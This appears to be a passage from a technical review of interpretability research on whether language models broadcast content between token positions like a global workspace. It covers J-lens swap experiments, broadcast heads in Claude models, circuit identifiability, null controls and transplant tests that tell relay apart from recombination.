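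A good test therefore compares the effect of rewording the instruction with that of resampling the data. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this for models that rate texts. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for the original and the reworded instruction shared 74.9% of their connections, while circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65 to 70%, so rewording made no more difference than resampling. Random circuits shared less than 5%.

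A model that does not reuse a circuit when the prompt format changes may also fail at the task. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models almost always got sums written in words wrong when they did not use their circuit for numerals. Using that circuit did not guarantee a right answer.

### The language-swap experiment

To test availability, an experimenter can keep the text the same and change only what the model has to do with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports two experiments of this kind, which both intervene with the J-lens. For two words such as "Spanish" and "French", the researchers measure how much of each word's J-lens vector an activation contains and exchange the two amounts:

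h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

Here V contains the two J-lens vectors, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps them. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The language experiment used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The model had four kinds of task:

- Explicit report: name the language of the passage.
- Flexible inference: name a famous author who wrote in that language, its word for "hello", or the currency used before the euro.
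- Continuation: write the next part of the passage.
- Anomaly detection: say whether the passage switches to another language partway through.

The name of the language appeared among the top J-lens readouts at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped it for another language at every token of the question. For a Spanish passage, the answers changed from Spanish to French, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, answers to the report and inference questions matched the new language in essentially every trial.

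The swap had almost no effect on the other two tasks. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

The model must use some information about the language to write Spanish, and it presumably gets that information from something the swap did not change. The source could be the words of the passage, since the swap changed only the question tokens, or parts of the activations outside the two J-lens vectors. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

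### The character-count experiment

The other experiment used eleven passages with several lines of similar length. To continue such a passage with line breaks in the right places, a model must track how many characters fit on a line. Gurnee and colleagues compared this task with two questions, one about the number of characters in a line and one about the first letter of that number when written as a word.

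In one passage, when the model only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared among the top three J-lens readouts at any position. Numbers appeared at twenty positions when it had to give the count, "46", and at even more when it had to give the count's first letter, "F", although it never wrote a number in that case. The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the model still broke the line in the same place.

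The other passages gave the same pattern. The table summarises both experiments:

| Information | Task | In the J-lens readout | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Naming it | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Author, greeting or currency | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Continuing the passage | Yes | No |
| Language | Detecting a switch | Yes | No |
| Line length | Breaking the line | Almost never | No |
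| Line length | Stating the count | Yes | Yes |
| Line length | First letter of the count | Yes, most often | Yes |

The unchanged line break is weak evidence on its own. The swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors, which does almost nothing if both amounts are close to zero. The more informative result is that the model broke lines correctly while its count was missing from the readout.

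### Presence, use and availability

A J-lens reading from a single task can show information that doesn't affect that task, as it did with the language during continuation. It can also omit information the model is using, as it did with line length.

A null result on an automatic task such as continuation is only weak evidence that content is unavailable to other processes. If Gurnee and colleagues had tried the language swap only on continuation, they would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the representation does nothing. Their results on the other questions show that several processes can use it.

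Continuing a French passage requires writing in French, but the process that continues it does not seem to take the language from the J-space. This counts against the strict standard on which every process must use what the workspace contains.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of automatic processing. But researchers could not use this definition to test the proposed workspace, because they would have to decide which tasks are automatic before running the swap, just as they have to decide in advance which tasks call for the content.

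The order of the question and the text also matters. In a related experiment, the question came before the passage. When the model had to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the top readouts. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, related words appeared at three positions in the same passage, so the question had changed what the model computed there. This shows that the model can bring the label into the J-space on demand, but not that the label was available when it was only predicting the next word.

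### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even on one task with fixed prompts, several incompatible explanations may fit the same measurements. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines identifiability in networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

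They found 85 circuits in this network that still gave the right output for every input when the rest of the network was removed. On average, each circuit was compatible with about 536 accounts of which logical operation each neuron performs. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying them out. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to neurons so that intervening on the algorithm always had the same effect as the matching intervention on the neurons.

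The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on up to four operations at once reduced the number. This is mildly encouraging for language models because they learn many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report a similar result for GPT-2. They trained a search to find circuits for the names task that overlap as little as possible. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time when all connections outside it were set to zero. Chen and colleagues argue that, unlike backup heads, such circuits coexist in normal operation.

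Their own figures raise doubts about this last claim. When they removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about the same as guessing between two names. Yet 93% of the larger circuit's connections were still in place. The larger circuit works in isolation but apparently could not do the task within the rest of the network, so its success in isolation is weak evidence that the intact model relies on it.

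More varied interventions can rule out some explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone, B alone and both together all reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are equally small. But if the experimenter sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, while an explanation with only B predicts 0. Only the explanation with both components passes all such tests. In a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

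### Null controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper lists similar cases in which saliency maps, probes and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

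The remedy it proposes is to run the same analysis on networks that lack the mechanism in question. If B such networks give scores T_1, …, T_B and the real network gives T, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

The choice of control can change the conclusion drawn from a probe. Probes trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT did better than chance in every layer, but they were not significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised versions of BERT. Much of the information was already in the words, and the random layers preserved it. When probes were trained to read the locations of places from Pythia-160M, those on the trained network eventually did better than those on random networks, but the embeddings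 alone explained about 45% of the variance.

Measurements of flow need the same check. An untrained network spreads its attention roughly equally over all visible positions. If the attention is exactly equal, then with three tokens and six layers, attention rollout attributes 73% of the third position to the first token. A high rollout share for an early token is therefore not evidence that training made it a broadcast hub.

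A random network is a poor control for patching because it cannot do the task, so patching has no behaviour to change. Swapping two unrelated vectors of the same size in the trained model would be a better control. Even without that control, the language swap partly rules out random damage as the explanation, because such damage would be very unlikely to turn "Hola" into "Bonjour".

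## Measured broadcast across positions in Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the most direct measurement so far of broadcast between token positions. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that specialise in copying J-space content from one position to others. When they removed these heads, the model almost stopped reporting a concept they had planted earlier in the text. In a separate experiment, they tested whether the model can use one concept vector to answer several kinds of question.

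### Scoring heads by their weights

The researchers scored each head from its weights alone, without running the model on any text. When position i attends to position j, a head adds A_ij W_OV x_j to the residual stream at i, where W_OV is the product of the head's value and output matrices. Two scores compare the effect of W_OV on J-lens vectors with its effect on random directions:

- Gain is the average length of W_OV v over the J-lens vectors v, divided by the average for random directions.
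- Label preservation measures whether the copies remain recognisable. If the head's output for the "France" vector is closer to that vector than to any other J-lens vector, "France" scores 1. If one other vector is closer, it scores 1/2, and if two are closer, 1/3. The final score is the average over all J-lens vectors minus the same average for random directions.

A head that swapped "France" and "China" could have a high gain but would do badly on label preservation. A head that tripled the length of every vector would copy the whole J-space perfectly, but its gain would be 1 and its label preservation 0, because it treats random directions the same way. The scores therefore measure selectivity, so a head that copies everything does not qualify, even if it carries a lot of J-space content.

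Gurnee and colleagues ranked the heads on each score and kept the worse of each head's two ranks, so a head ranked 30th on both scores places above one ranked 1st and 400th. They called the top 1% broadcast heads. They considered only heads in the workspace layers, which run from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. The 1% cut-off is a convention, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that these heads carry most of the J-space content that moves between positions.

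Any set of vectors has a top 1% of heads, so the scores mean little without a comparison. The researchers repeated the selection for five other sets:

- the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them but changes where they point
- three groups of features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of recurring directions. The groups differed in how sharply a feature's J-lens readout concentrates on a few tokens
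- the output weights of neurons in the feed-forward layers.

The heads selected for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for any comparison set. Among the autoencoder features, those with the sharpest J-lens readouts had the highest-scoring heads. The rotated vectors are the most informative control because they rule out the set's geometry alone as the cause of high scores.

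The result may still be partly circular, even with the control. A J-lens vector is by definition a direction with a large average effect on current and later outputs. Effects on later positions must pass through attention, so we should expect some heads to copy these vectors well. Rescoring the heads with the version of the lens that excludes later positions would show how much of the result follows from the definition.

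### Capacity and traffic

W_OV describes what a head would do with content at a position it attends to. How much of that content arrives also depends on the attention weight, which varies with the text. A head that attends to a start token in a particular prompt moves nothing from the text, however high its scores. High scores therefore show that a head can carry J-space content, but not how much it moved in a given run.

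A second analysis of the weights also covers queries and keys. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each head in the next layer reads a given direction and how strongly each head in the previous layer writes it, then calculated how much these strengths vary between heads. In the value and output weights, the strengths varied much more for directions close to the J-space than for other directions, but in the query and key weights they varied only somewhat more. The researchers conclude that attention moves J-space content, while the signals that determine where heads attend lie partly outside the J-space.

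High variation means that a few heads handle these directions far more strongly than the rest. This is compatible with broadcast, since one head can pass content to every later position, but it does not show that many different heads read the content. The evidence that many components read it comes from the feed-forward layers, which process the content at each position. Within the workspace layers, the feed-forward layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. The researchers measured this by feeding in each vector on its own, and note that the response could differ when other information is present.

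### Removing the broadcast heads

To test whether the model depends on the broadcast heads, the researchers set those heads' outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same to five random sets of heads, each with as many heads as the broadcast set and drawn from the same layers.

| Measure | Intact model | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original top 25 J-lens tokens still in the top 25 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
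| Positions where the predicted next token changes | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept | 0.54 | 0.09 | slightly above 0.54 |

The first two rows come from ordinary text. At the most affected layers, about eight of the 25 tokens dropped out of the readout without the broadcast heads, compared with three or four without the random heads. The broadcast heads evidently influence what is in the J-space, but about two thirds of the readout remained without them. The rest may come from computation at the position itself or from other heads, and some of it may reflect self-repair by later components.

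Gurnee and colleagues infer from the small change in predictions that the broadcast heads act on the J-space "rather than directly on the output". The control, which removed random heads, weakens this inference. Removing the broadcast heads displaced 2.4 times as many J-lens tokens as the control and changed 2.5 times as many predictions, so relative to the control it disrupted the output about as much as the J-space. The comparison is rough because a list of 25 tokens changes more easily than a single top prediction, but this is true of both kinds of removal.

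The third row is the strongest evidence of flow between positions. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. They then added the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" at every token of the user's message. The model named the concept in its answer, so the content had to move from the positions of the user's message to those of the answer. The model did not say "lightning" earlier in the answer, which suggests that the vector made the concept available for report without forcing the model to say it.

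Another version of the experiment shows that these reports depend mostly on the J-space part of a concept. The researchers split a concept's average activation into a part inside the J-space, with about 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Injecting the J-space part led to reports nearly as often as injecting a pure J-lens vector, while injecting the remainder led to few reports, even at several times the strength.

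Zeroing the broadcast heads reduced the rate of reports by five sixths. But zeroing a head removes everything it carries, and these heads may also carry information about the question or the task of reporting a thought. Zeroing random heads controls for general damage, but not for the loss of this information. A narrower test would remove only the injected direction from the heads' outputs. The experiment also favors these heads, because the researchers selected them for copying the same kind of vector that they then injected. Content that the model produces itself may travel in a different form.

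Removing the broadcast heads also made the model use less experiential language when describing its own processing. The drop was about a third of the large one Gurnee and colleagues found when they directly suppressed the strongest J-space content. Removing random heads left the language essentially unchanged.

### One concept vector and many questions

To test whether several processes can use the same content, Gurnee and colleagues wrote sets of prompts that each require a different fact about the same thing, such as "The capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". In every prompt, they made the same swap between the J-lens vectors for France and China. If each process uses this vector, the answers should change to China's capital, language and continent, and in this example they did.

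The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 pairs of items per question. The swap put the expected new answer first in 76 of 192 trials. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. The other 34 successes came from the 96 trials for months and animals, and most were for months. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101.

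Failures were most common where the original concept was weakly present in the J-space. The researchers suggest that the results for numbers may arise because the model calculates with small numbers outside the workspace, or because it represents them in a form that the vectors for number words do not capture. The results therefore support a shared format for countries but do not establish how far it extends to other content.

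For countries, this comes close to measuring U(c, t), the effect of one content on one task, across several tasks. But the four tasks were similar, since each asked for a fact about a named country. The swap also applied at every token position, including the last, where the model produces its answer. Each process could read the new country at its own position, so the result would have been the same if no J-space content had moved between positions. The language swap has a similar limitation because it changed the tokens of the question itself.

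Unlike the previous design, the injected-thought experiment requires content to cross positions, but it tests only one use of that content, naming it. Combining the two designs would mean changing a concept at its source and then asking the model many different questions at later positions.

### Replication on an open model

Anthropic invited three outside comments on the paper, one of which includes a replication. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, did the replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They computed the lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, while the original used 1,000 prompts.

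Their results were mixed. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. The workspace layers formed two or three overlapping bands instead of a single block. Tests on translation and typing errors replicated, but those on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks experimenter error or the weaker model could explain the failures. On questions that need two steps, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate country. In Qwen, the intermediate swap may therefore have worked only because "France" and "Paris" have related vectors. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against this explanation in Sonnet 4.5, where the intermediate swap took effect at earlier layers than the answer swap.

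The listed replications do not cover the broadcast heads, but one involves information moving between positions. In the original experiment, the model copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "orange" appeared in the J-lens readout in the middle of the word "crookedly". Nothing in the copied sentence suggests fruit, so information from the instruction must have reached that position through attention. Nanda reports moderate success repeating this experiment on Qwen. The experiment does not identify which heads carried the information.

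The team also noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences, often at punctuation marks and line breaks. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but only when the team steered at several positions together. The information may exist in several copies, as we would expect of broadcast content, or steering at one position may have been too weak.

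Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. The argument rests partly on efficiency, since if many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, they can share a single direction instead of needing a separate code for each pair. Nanda is less sure of the detailed claims about the structure of the J-space, including those about broadcast heads, because the evidence may have other explanations or may not carry over to other models.

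### A set, a stream or a workspace

In another of the comments, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Privileged set: some representations in the model are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- Privileged stream: these representations also form a unified whole, for instance because shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has.
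- Workspace: the stream also has the structure described by global workspace theory, with modules that all receive its contents.

They see strong support for a privileged set of representations. Showing that these form a stream would take more evidence, because each could become available through a separate mechanism. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence on each other. The J-lens picks out any vector with large effects on later output, so the fact that it finds them all does not show that they belong together.

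Broadcast heads are the kind of shared mechanism that would unify a stream, but Butlin and co-authors find the evidence "inconclusive at present" because the scores are averages. Suppose a head's average score for label preservation is 0.5 before the correction for random directions. Every J-lens vector might be the second-best match to its own copy, or half of the vectors might be preserved perfectly while the other half become unrecognisable. In the second case, the head carries only part of the J-space. This is quite likely for a single head, because it works in a small space while the J-lens vectors in the workspace layers spread over most of the residual stream's dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found most of the broadcast heads in the first half of the workspace layers, where the vectors are least spread out and a single head can carry a larger share of them.

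A stream depends on whether the heads cover the J-space together. The injected-thought experiment offers some evidence on this, although Butlin and co-authors do not use it this way. If the heads served only a few kinds of concept, the model should have kept reporting the others after the heads were removed. The fall to 0.09 suggests that the heads jointly carry most of the concepts tested, unless removing them damaged the model's ability to report thoughts in general. Publishing results for each concept and scores for each vector would help to decide between these explanations.

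The lack of obvious modules in a transformer is also a problem for the strongest claim, although Butlin and co-authors do not object to the term "global workspace" for the findings.

### Ignition and recurrence

The third comment, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026). They see close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace. Both hold reportable content, have limited capacity and connect widely with other processes, and both seem to matter more for deliberate reasoning than for routine tasks. But Dehaene and Naccache write that ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of content into the workspace, "remains to be fully demonstrated".

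Partly in response to their questions, Anthropic's researchers added an experiment with ambiguous input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation at that position changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth, where the workspace layers begin, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Even with the most ambiguous blends, it was close to one of the two countries in most sentences.

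This switch resembles ignition more than the attention formula would suggest. However, it is not specific to the J-space, because the part of the activation outside the J-space also became all-or-none, though somewhat later and less sharply. The researchers measured the switch only at the position of the blended word. A test closer to ignition in the brain would check whether later positions receive the winning country at the same threshold.

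Another added experiment tested whether extra tasks compete with each other. The model had to keep a concept in mind and solve an arithmetic problem while copying a sentence. The arithmetic answer reached the top five J-lens tokens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a sign of limited capacity, but are unsure whether the limit resembles the human one.

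They also suggest that successive layers could partly make up for the lack of recurrence within a forward pass. The location of the broadcast heads fits this, because content that arrives in the first half of the workspace layers still has many layers left to process it. However, the number of remaining layers limits how long processes can exchange information.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing the ability to link two events across a gap in time, which they believe requires conscious access. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", and the number of words in between varies. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. If these results hold, they would tie long-range retrieval to the J-space, but they would not show that the model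 keeps "violin" active throughout the gap, as a person must, because attention can reach the first word directly from the end.

### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measures a different kind of ignition, the abruptness with which information becomes readable from one layer to the next. The method trains a simple classifier, or probe, on the activations in each layer to predict something about the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ:

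accuracy(ℓ) = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here a and b are the lowest and highest accuracy, ℓ₀ is the layer where accuracy is halfway between them, and β is the steepness, which is used as the index. Rahbar repeated this with inputs degraded by different amounts, for example by masking some of the words.

The average index was 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba models, which have no attention. Huginn-3.5B, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly, had an index of 111.0 across its layers and 234.8 across its repetitions. With randomly shuffled labels, which leave the probes nothing real to learn, the average was 11.8. Rahbar also predicted that the index would rise with model size and input strength, but the results confirmed neither.

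The averages are hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, the main part of the rise in accuracy takes 4.39/β layers, which is 0.03 layers for an index β of 130, 0.06 for 68.7, and only 0.37 even for the shuffled labels. A probe can read a model only once per layer, so the accuracy curves contain almost no information about differences this small.

The index also differs from tests for ignition in the brain, in which researchers vary the strength of a stimulus and look for a sudden change in the response. Rahbar holds the strength fixed for each curve and follows accuracy through the layers. Information can become readable abruptly at one layer even if the response grows gradually with the strength of the input. The experiment with blended countries is closer to the brain tests because it varies the input.

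The main limitation for measuring broadcast is that the probes read only the final token. High accuracy there can show that information about earlier words has reached that position, since the last word alone rarely determines whether a sentence is grammatical. But the accuracy curve would look the same whether every other position had received the information or none had. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe can learn to read information that no later layer uses.

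## Tests that could settle whether content is globally available

In He and Wu's football example, one module (the source) stores who holds each object, and another (the receiver) stores where each person is. The researchers call the process recombination if the receiver looks up the holder's location in its own memory, and relay if it forwards a finished answer from the source. Neither accuracy nor ablation can distinguish the two.

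An ordinary patch has the same problem. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. An experimenter asks where the football is, but replaces the source's message with the one it sent for another text, the donor. Usually the donor text would differ only in giving the football to Bill. The answer would then be "hospital" whether the receiver looked up Bill or just forwarded the donor's answer. He and Wu also move Bill to the kitchen in the donor text, so that each explanation predicts a different answer:

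| Donor text | Message ignored | Relay | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill has the football and is in the hospital | room | hospital | hospital |
| Bill has the football and is in the kitchen | room | kitchen | hospital |

With the second donor, "hospital" is wrong for both texts. It is right only for a mixture that combines the donor's football holder with the original locations, so it is called the hybrid answer.

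### Four tests on a built-in workspace

He and Wu developed their tests on AFGW, a language model with only 6.9 million parameters whose routes between modules are all known to them. Its four modules compute each token of an answer in four rounds. In each round, the modules write messages that compete for the workspace, and every module then receives the same weighted mixture of them. Information from the source module can reach the receiver only through this mixture. Four such models answered 98% of new questions that require both memories.

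The first test sets everything the modules receive from the workspace to zero. This lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that need more than one memory, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one. The models then got 21 to 27% of the multi-memory questions right. The best possible guesses from the receiver's memory alone would have scored 46 to 53%, so the models had come to depend on the workspace more than their architecture required.

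The second test transplants the source's message from the donor run into another run. With the transplant, the share of hybrid answers rose from 0.4% to 97.2% of 2,048 cases. The models gave the donor run's answer in only 1.0% of cases, so they were combining the transplanted message with information from the run that received it.

The third test examines whether a message changes what the receiver looks up in its memory or affects the receiver's internal state directly. When the researchers kept the transplanted message but restored the receiver's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and inserted only the changed queries, the answer matched that of the full transplant, again in 2,047 cases. The changed queries were therefore necessary and sufficient for the effect. The queries also specified which person to look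 up. When the researchers inserted queries from a donor text in which Cara has the football, the models gave Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 before.

The fourth test is whether one message can serve several receivers. In a variant of the network, one source sends to three receivers, which store each person's location, colour and access rights. After a single transplant, all three gave their own hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 episodes, compared with 3% before. This is close to the limit set by the models' ordinary errors, since all three receivers were right in only 85% of episodes without intervention.

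This is the closest of the four to a test of global availability, but the three receivers all perform the same operation, looking up a person in a table. The result therefore shows that several receivers can use the same message, but not that different kinds of process can. The researchers had also connected all three receivers to one workspace, whereas in a pretrained model it is unclear whether a shared message exists.

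### Relay and unused broadcasts

The transplant test would be of little use if it always found recombination. He and Wu therefore built small networks whose design allowed only relay or only recombination, and the test gave the right verdict in all 4,096 cases. They also trained two models that differed only in their training data. In both, the source could read both memories and so could work out the whole answer. For one of them, they randomised the receiver's relevant records during training, which made the receiver's own knowledge useless. The table shows results on 512 new questions, with all records intact:

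| Measure | Trained with randomised records | Trained with intact records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after an ordinary patch | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer after a transplant with three possible answers | 512 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer after the same transplant | 0 | 512 |

One model relays and the other recombines, although the two would look alike on the first three measures. Randomising the records in a quarter of the training examples was enough to make four further models relay in most cases. Without this randomisation, models recombined even when the source could have done all the computation. We therefore cannot tell from a network's architecture whether it will learn to relay or recombine.

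A trained model may also make no use of its broadcast. In another design, He and Wu let one module read all the records and connected the workspace directly to the output. Two models with this design answered every question correctly. Replacing the broadcast with a donor's in all four rounds changed none of 2,048 answers, because the module that read the records could complete both steps by itself. Zeroing the workspace where the output reads it, however, made 405 answers wrong. These models used their workspace to prepare output but hardly at all for communication between modules, so an experimenter who only deleted the whole workspace could have mistaken the damage for evidence of broadcast.

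### When another route can take over

In a language model, content can usually reach a later position by more than one route. To imitate this, He and Wu added a second route between the source and the receiver and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples. The two resulting models answered 364 and 363 of 512 questions correctly. Zeroing the workspace reduced those counts by only 22 and 6, which suggests that the models barely relied on it.

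Transplanting one message nevertheless changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size, so the models were using the workspace even though they could manage without it. These numbers are far below those for the main models, probably because the second route still carried the original holder's name. A transplant on the second route alone changed 171 and 123 answers, so the models were using both routes.

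The type of ablation also mattered. Replacing the broadcast with one from an unrelated input made the models lose 96 and 84 answers, several times as many as zeroing it did. Training had prepared these models for an empty workspace but not a misleading one. So when other routes exist, a small loss after zeroing is poor evidence that a channel is unused.

The third test identifies where the receiver uses the content but not how the content got there. Restoring the receiver's queries undid the transplant on the second route too, in 419 of 420 changed cases, because content from both routes acts through the same memory lookup.

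### A first trial on a pretrained transformer

He and Wu also ran the second and third tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first read who owned an object and answered with the owner's name. A new message then listed a locker code for each name and asked for the code belonging to the name in the previous answer. At layer 4, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the name with the vector from a donor conversation with a different owner.

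Hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128. The transplant changed 72 answers in total. Restoring the original attention weights at the answer position in layers 20 to 27 returned the original answer in 71 of the 72, while restoring the value vectors alone did so in only 18. So the name acted mainly by directing attention to the right line of the list. Attention weights alone would not have shown this, because a large weight on a line does not show its cause.

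The trial shows that the method works in a transformer, but it does not settle whether content is globally available. The model had already written out the name, and a vector at layer 4 probably still represents mostly that word, so the trial did not test whether the model shares an inference it has not written down. The list also came after the name, so the causal mask kept the name's position from containing a code that came later, which ruled out relay from that position. The researchers did not run the several-receivers test on this model.

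Experiments on larger models provide some evidence about unspoken content. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

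These swaps have the same problem as the ordinary patch. Ants have six legs in every text, so a vector that contained "six" would produce the same answer as one that contained only "ant". Gurnee and colleagues had to distinguish these two cases by the layers at which each swap took effect. If the prompt states made-up facts, the experimenter can vary them between texts so that the two explanations predict different answers.

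### Four hypotheses and what they predict

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart an equivalence class. To choose between them, an experimenter needs a new kind of intervention. Take the country that a model infers at "Lisbon" in "Ana grew up in Lisbon", followed by various questions that depend on it. There are at least four possibilities:

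- Unused: the model infers the country at "Lisbon", but later positions ignore the result and start again from the word.
- Relay: the position of "Lisbon" prepares finished answers, and later positions pass them on.
- Separate links: the process behind each question combines the country with other knowledge, but receives it through its own heads and in its own format.
- Workspace: all these processes read the country in one shared format, which has room for only a few contents at a time.

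Relay is a serious possibility for familiar facts. Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2 gathers many attributes of a subject at the subject's last token, before the text has indicated which one will be needed.

The table compares what the four hypotheses predict for each instrument in a typical case. It is this report's own synthesis, not a result from any one source.

| Instrument | Unused | Relay | Separate links | Workspace |
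|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, rollout | Any value | Any value | Any value | Any value |
| Contribution graphs, gradients | Any value | High, unless effects saturate or cancel | Same as relay | Same as relay |
| Knockout of edges from "Lisbon" | Failure only if the word is needed | Failure, unless another route takes over | Same as relay | Same as relay |
| Patching the country, one question | Original answer | New answer, if the patch includes it | New answer | New answer |
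| Transplant with three possible answers | Original answer | Donor's answer | Hybrid answer | Hybrid answer |
| Direction learned from one question, tested on the others | No effect | Little effect | Little effect | Hybrid answers throughout |
| Joint knockout of the heads that serve one question | No effect | Depends on how answers travel | Only that question fails | All the questions fail |
| Adding further contents | No effect | No clear prediction | Little interference | Interference on all questions |

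The tests in the first four rows, which cover the most commonly used instruments, cannot distinguish between relay, separate links and a workspace. The transplant can identify relay but not a workspace. He and Wu's results confirm this, because networks in which receivers attend directly to one another's messages also gave hybrid answers in 410 and 399 of 512 cases. Only the tests in the last three rows distinguish separate links from a workspace. A model that broadcast content in a shared format without a tight limit on capacity would match the workspace column in every row except the last.

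### A decisive experiment

The following proposal extends the several-receivers test to inferred content in a pretrained model. The text says that Ana grew up in Lisbon. A made-up notice gives visitors from Portugal a green badge and those from Norway a blue one. It also assigns each country a fee, a guide and a place in a queue. The model then gets one of four questions:

- What colour is Ana's badge?
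- What is Ana's fee plus ten?
- What is the last letter of the name of Ana's guide?
- Which country's group comes directly after Ana's?

These require a lookup, a sum, spelling and ordering, so they vary more than He and Wu's three receivers. Each also depends on Ana's country, which the text never states. Questions that the model can answer by copying from the text could fail to detect a workspace. Suppressing J-space content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost no effect on classifying sentiment or finding a phrase in a passage, but it badly impaired translation and multi-step reasoning.

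#### Transplants at a single source

In the donor text, Ana grew up in Oslo and the notice gives Norwegians a red badge. After the transplant, "green" means that the model did not use the content, "red" means relay, and "blue" means recombination. The other three questions need distinct answers of the same kind. The experimenter should run the test once with the notice before the sentence about Ana, so that relay is possible, and once with the notice after it, where the mask rules relay out. The rate of "red" answers in the second version then shows how often that answer comes up by accident.

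Transplanting the whole vector would also change the word "Lisbon". A second set of runs should therefore keep the word and patch only the direction that represents the country, which can be learned from other cities. The patch must cover every position that already holds a copy of the country, such as the full stop, but must not touch the notice or the question. The new country can then influence the answer only if attention carries it to later positions, unlike in the Claude experiment with one country vector and many questions.

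Because the question comes last, each of the four questions can follow the same patched vectors. The main result would be how often the model gives all four hybrid answers. The model's ordinary errors limit this rate. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right 66% of the time. The fair comparison is with the unpatched model on a text in which Ana grew up in Oslo and the original notice applies.

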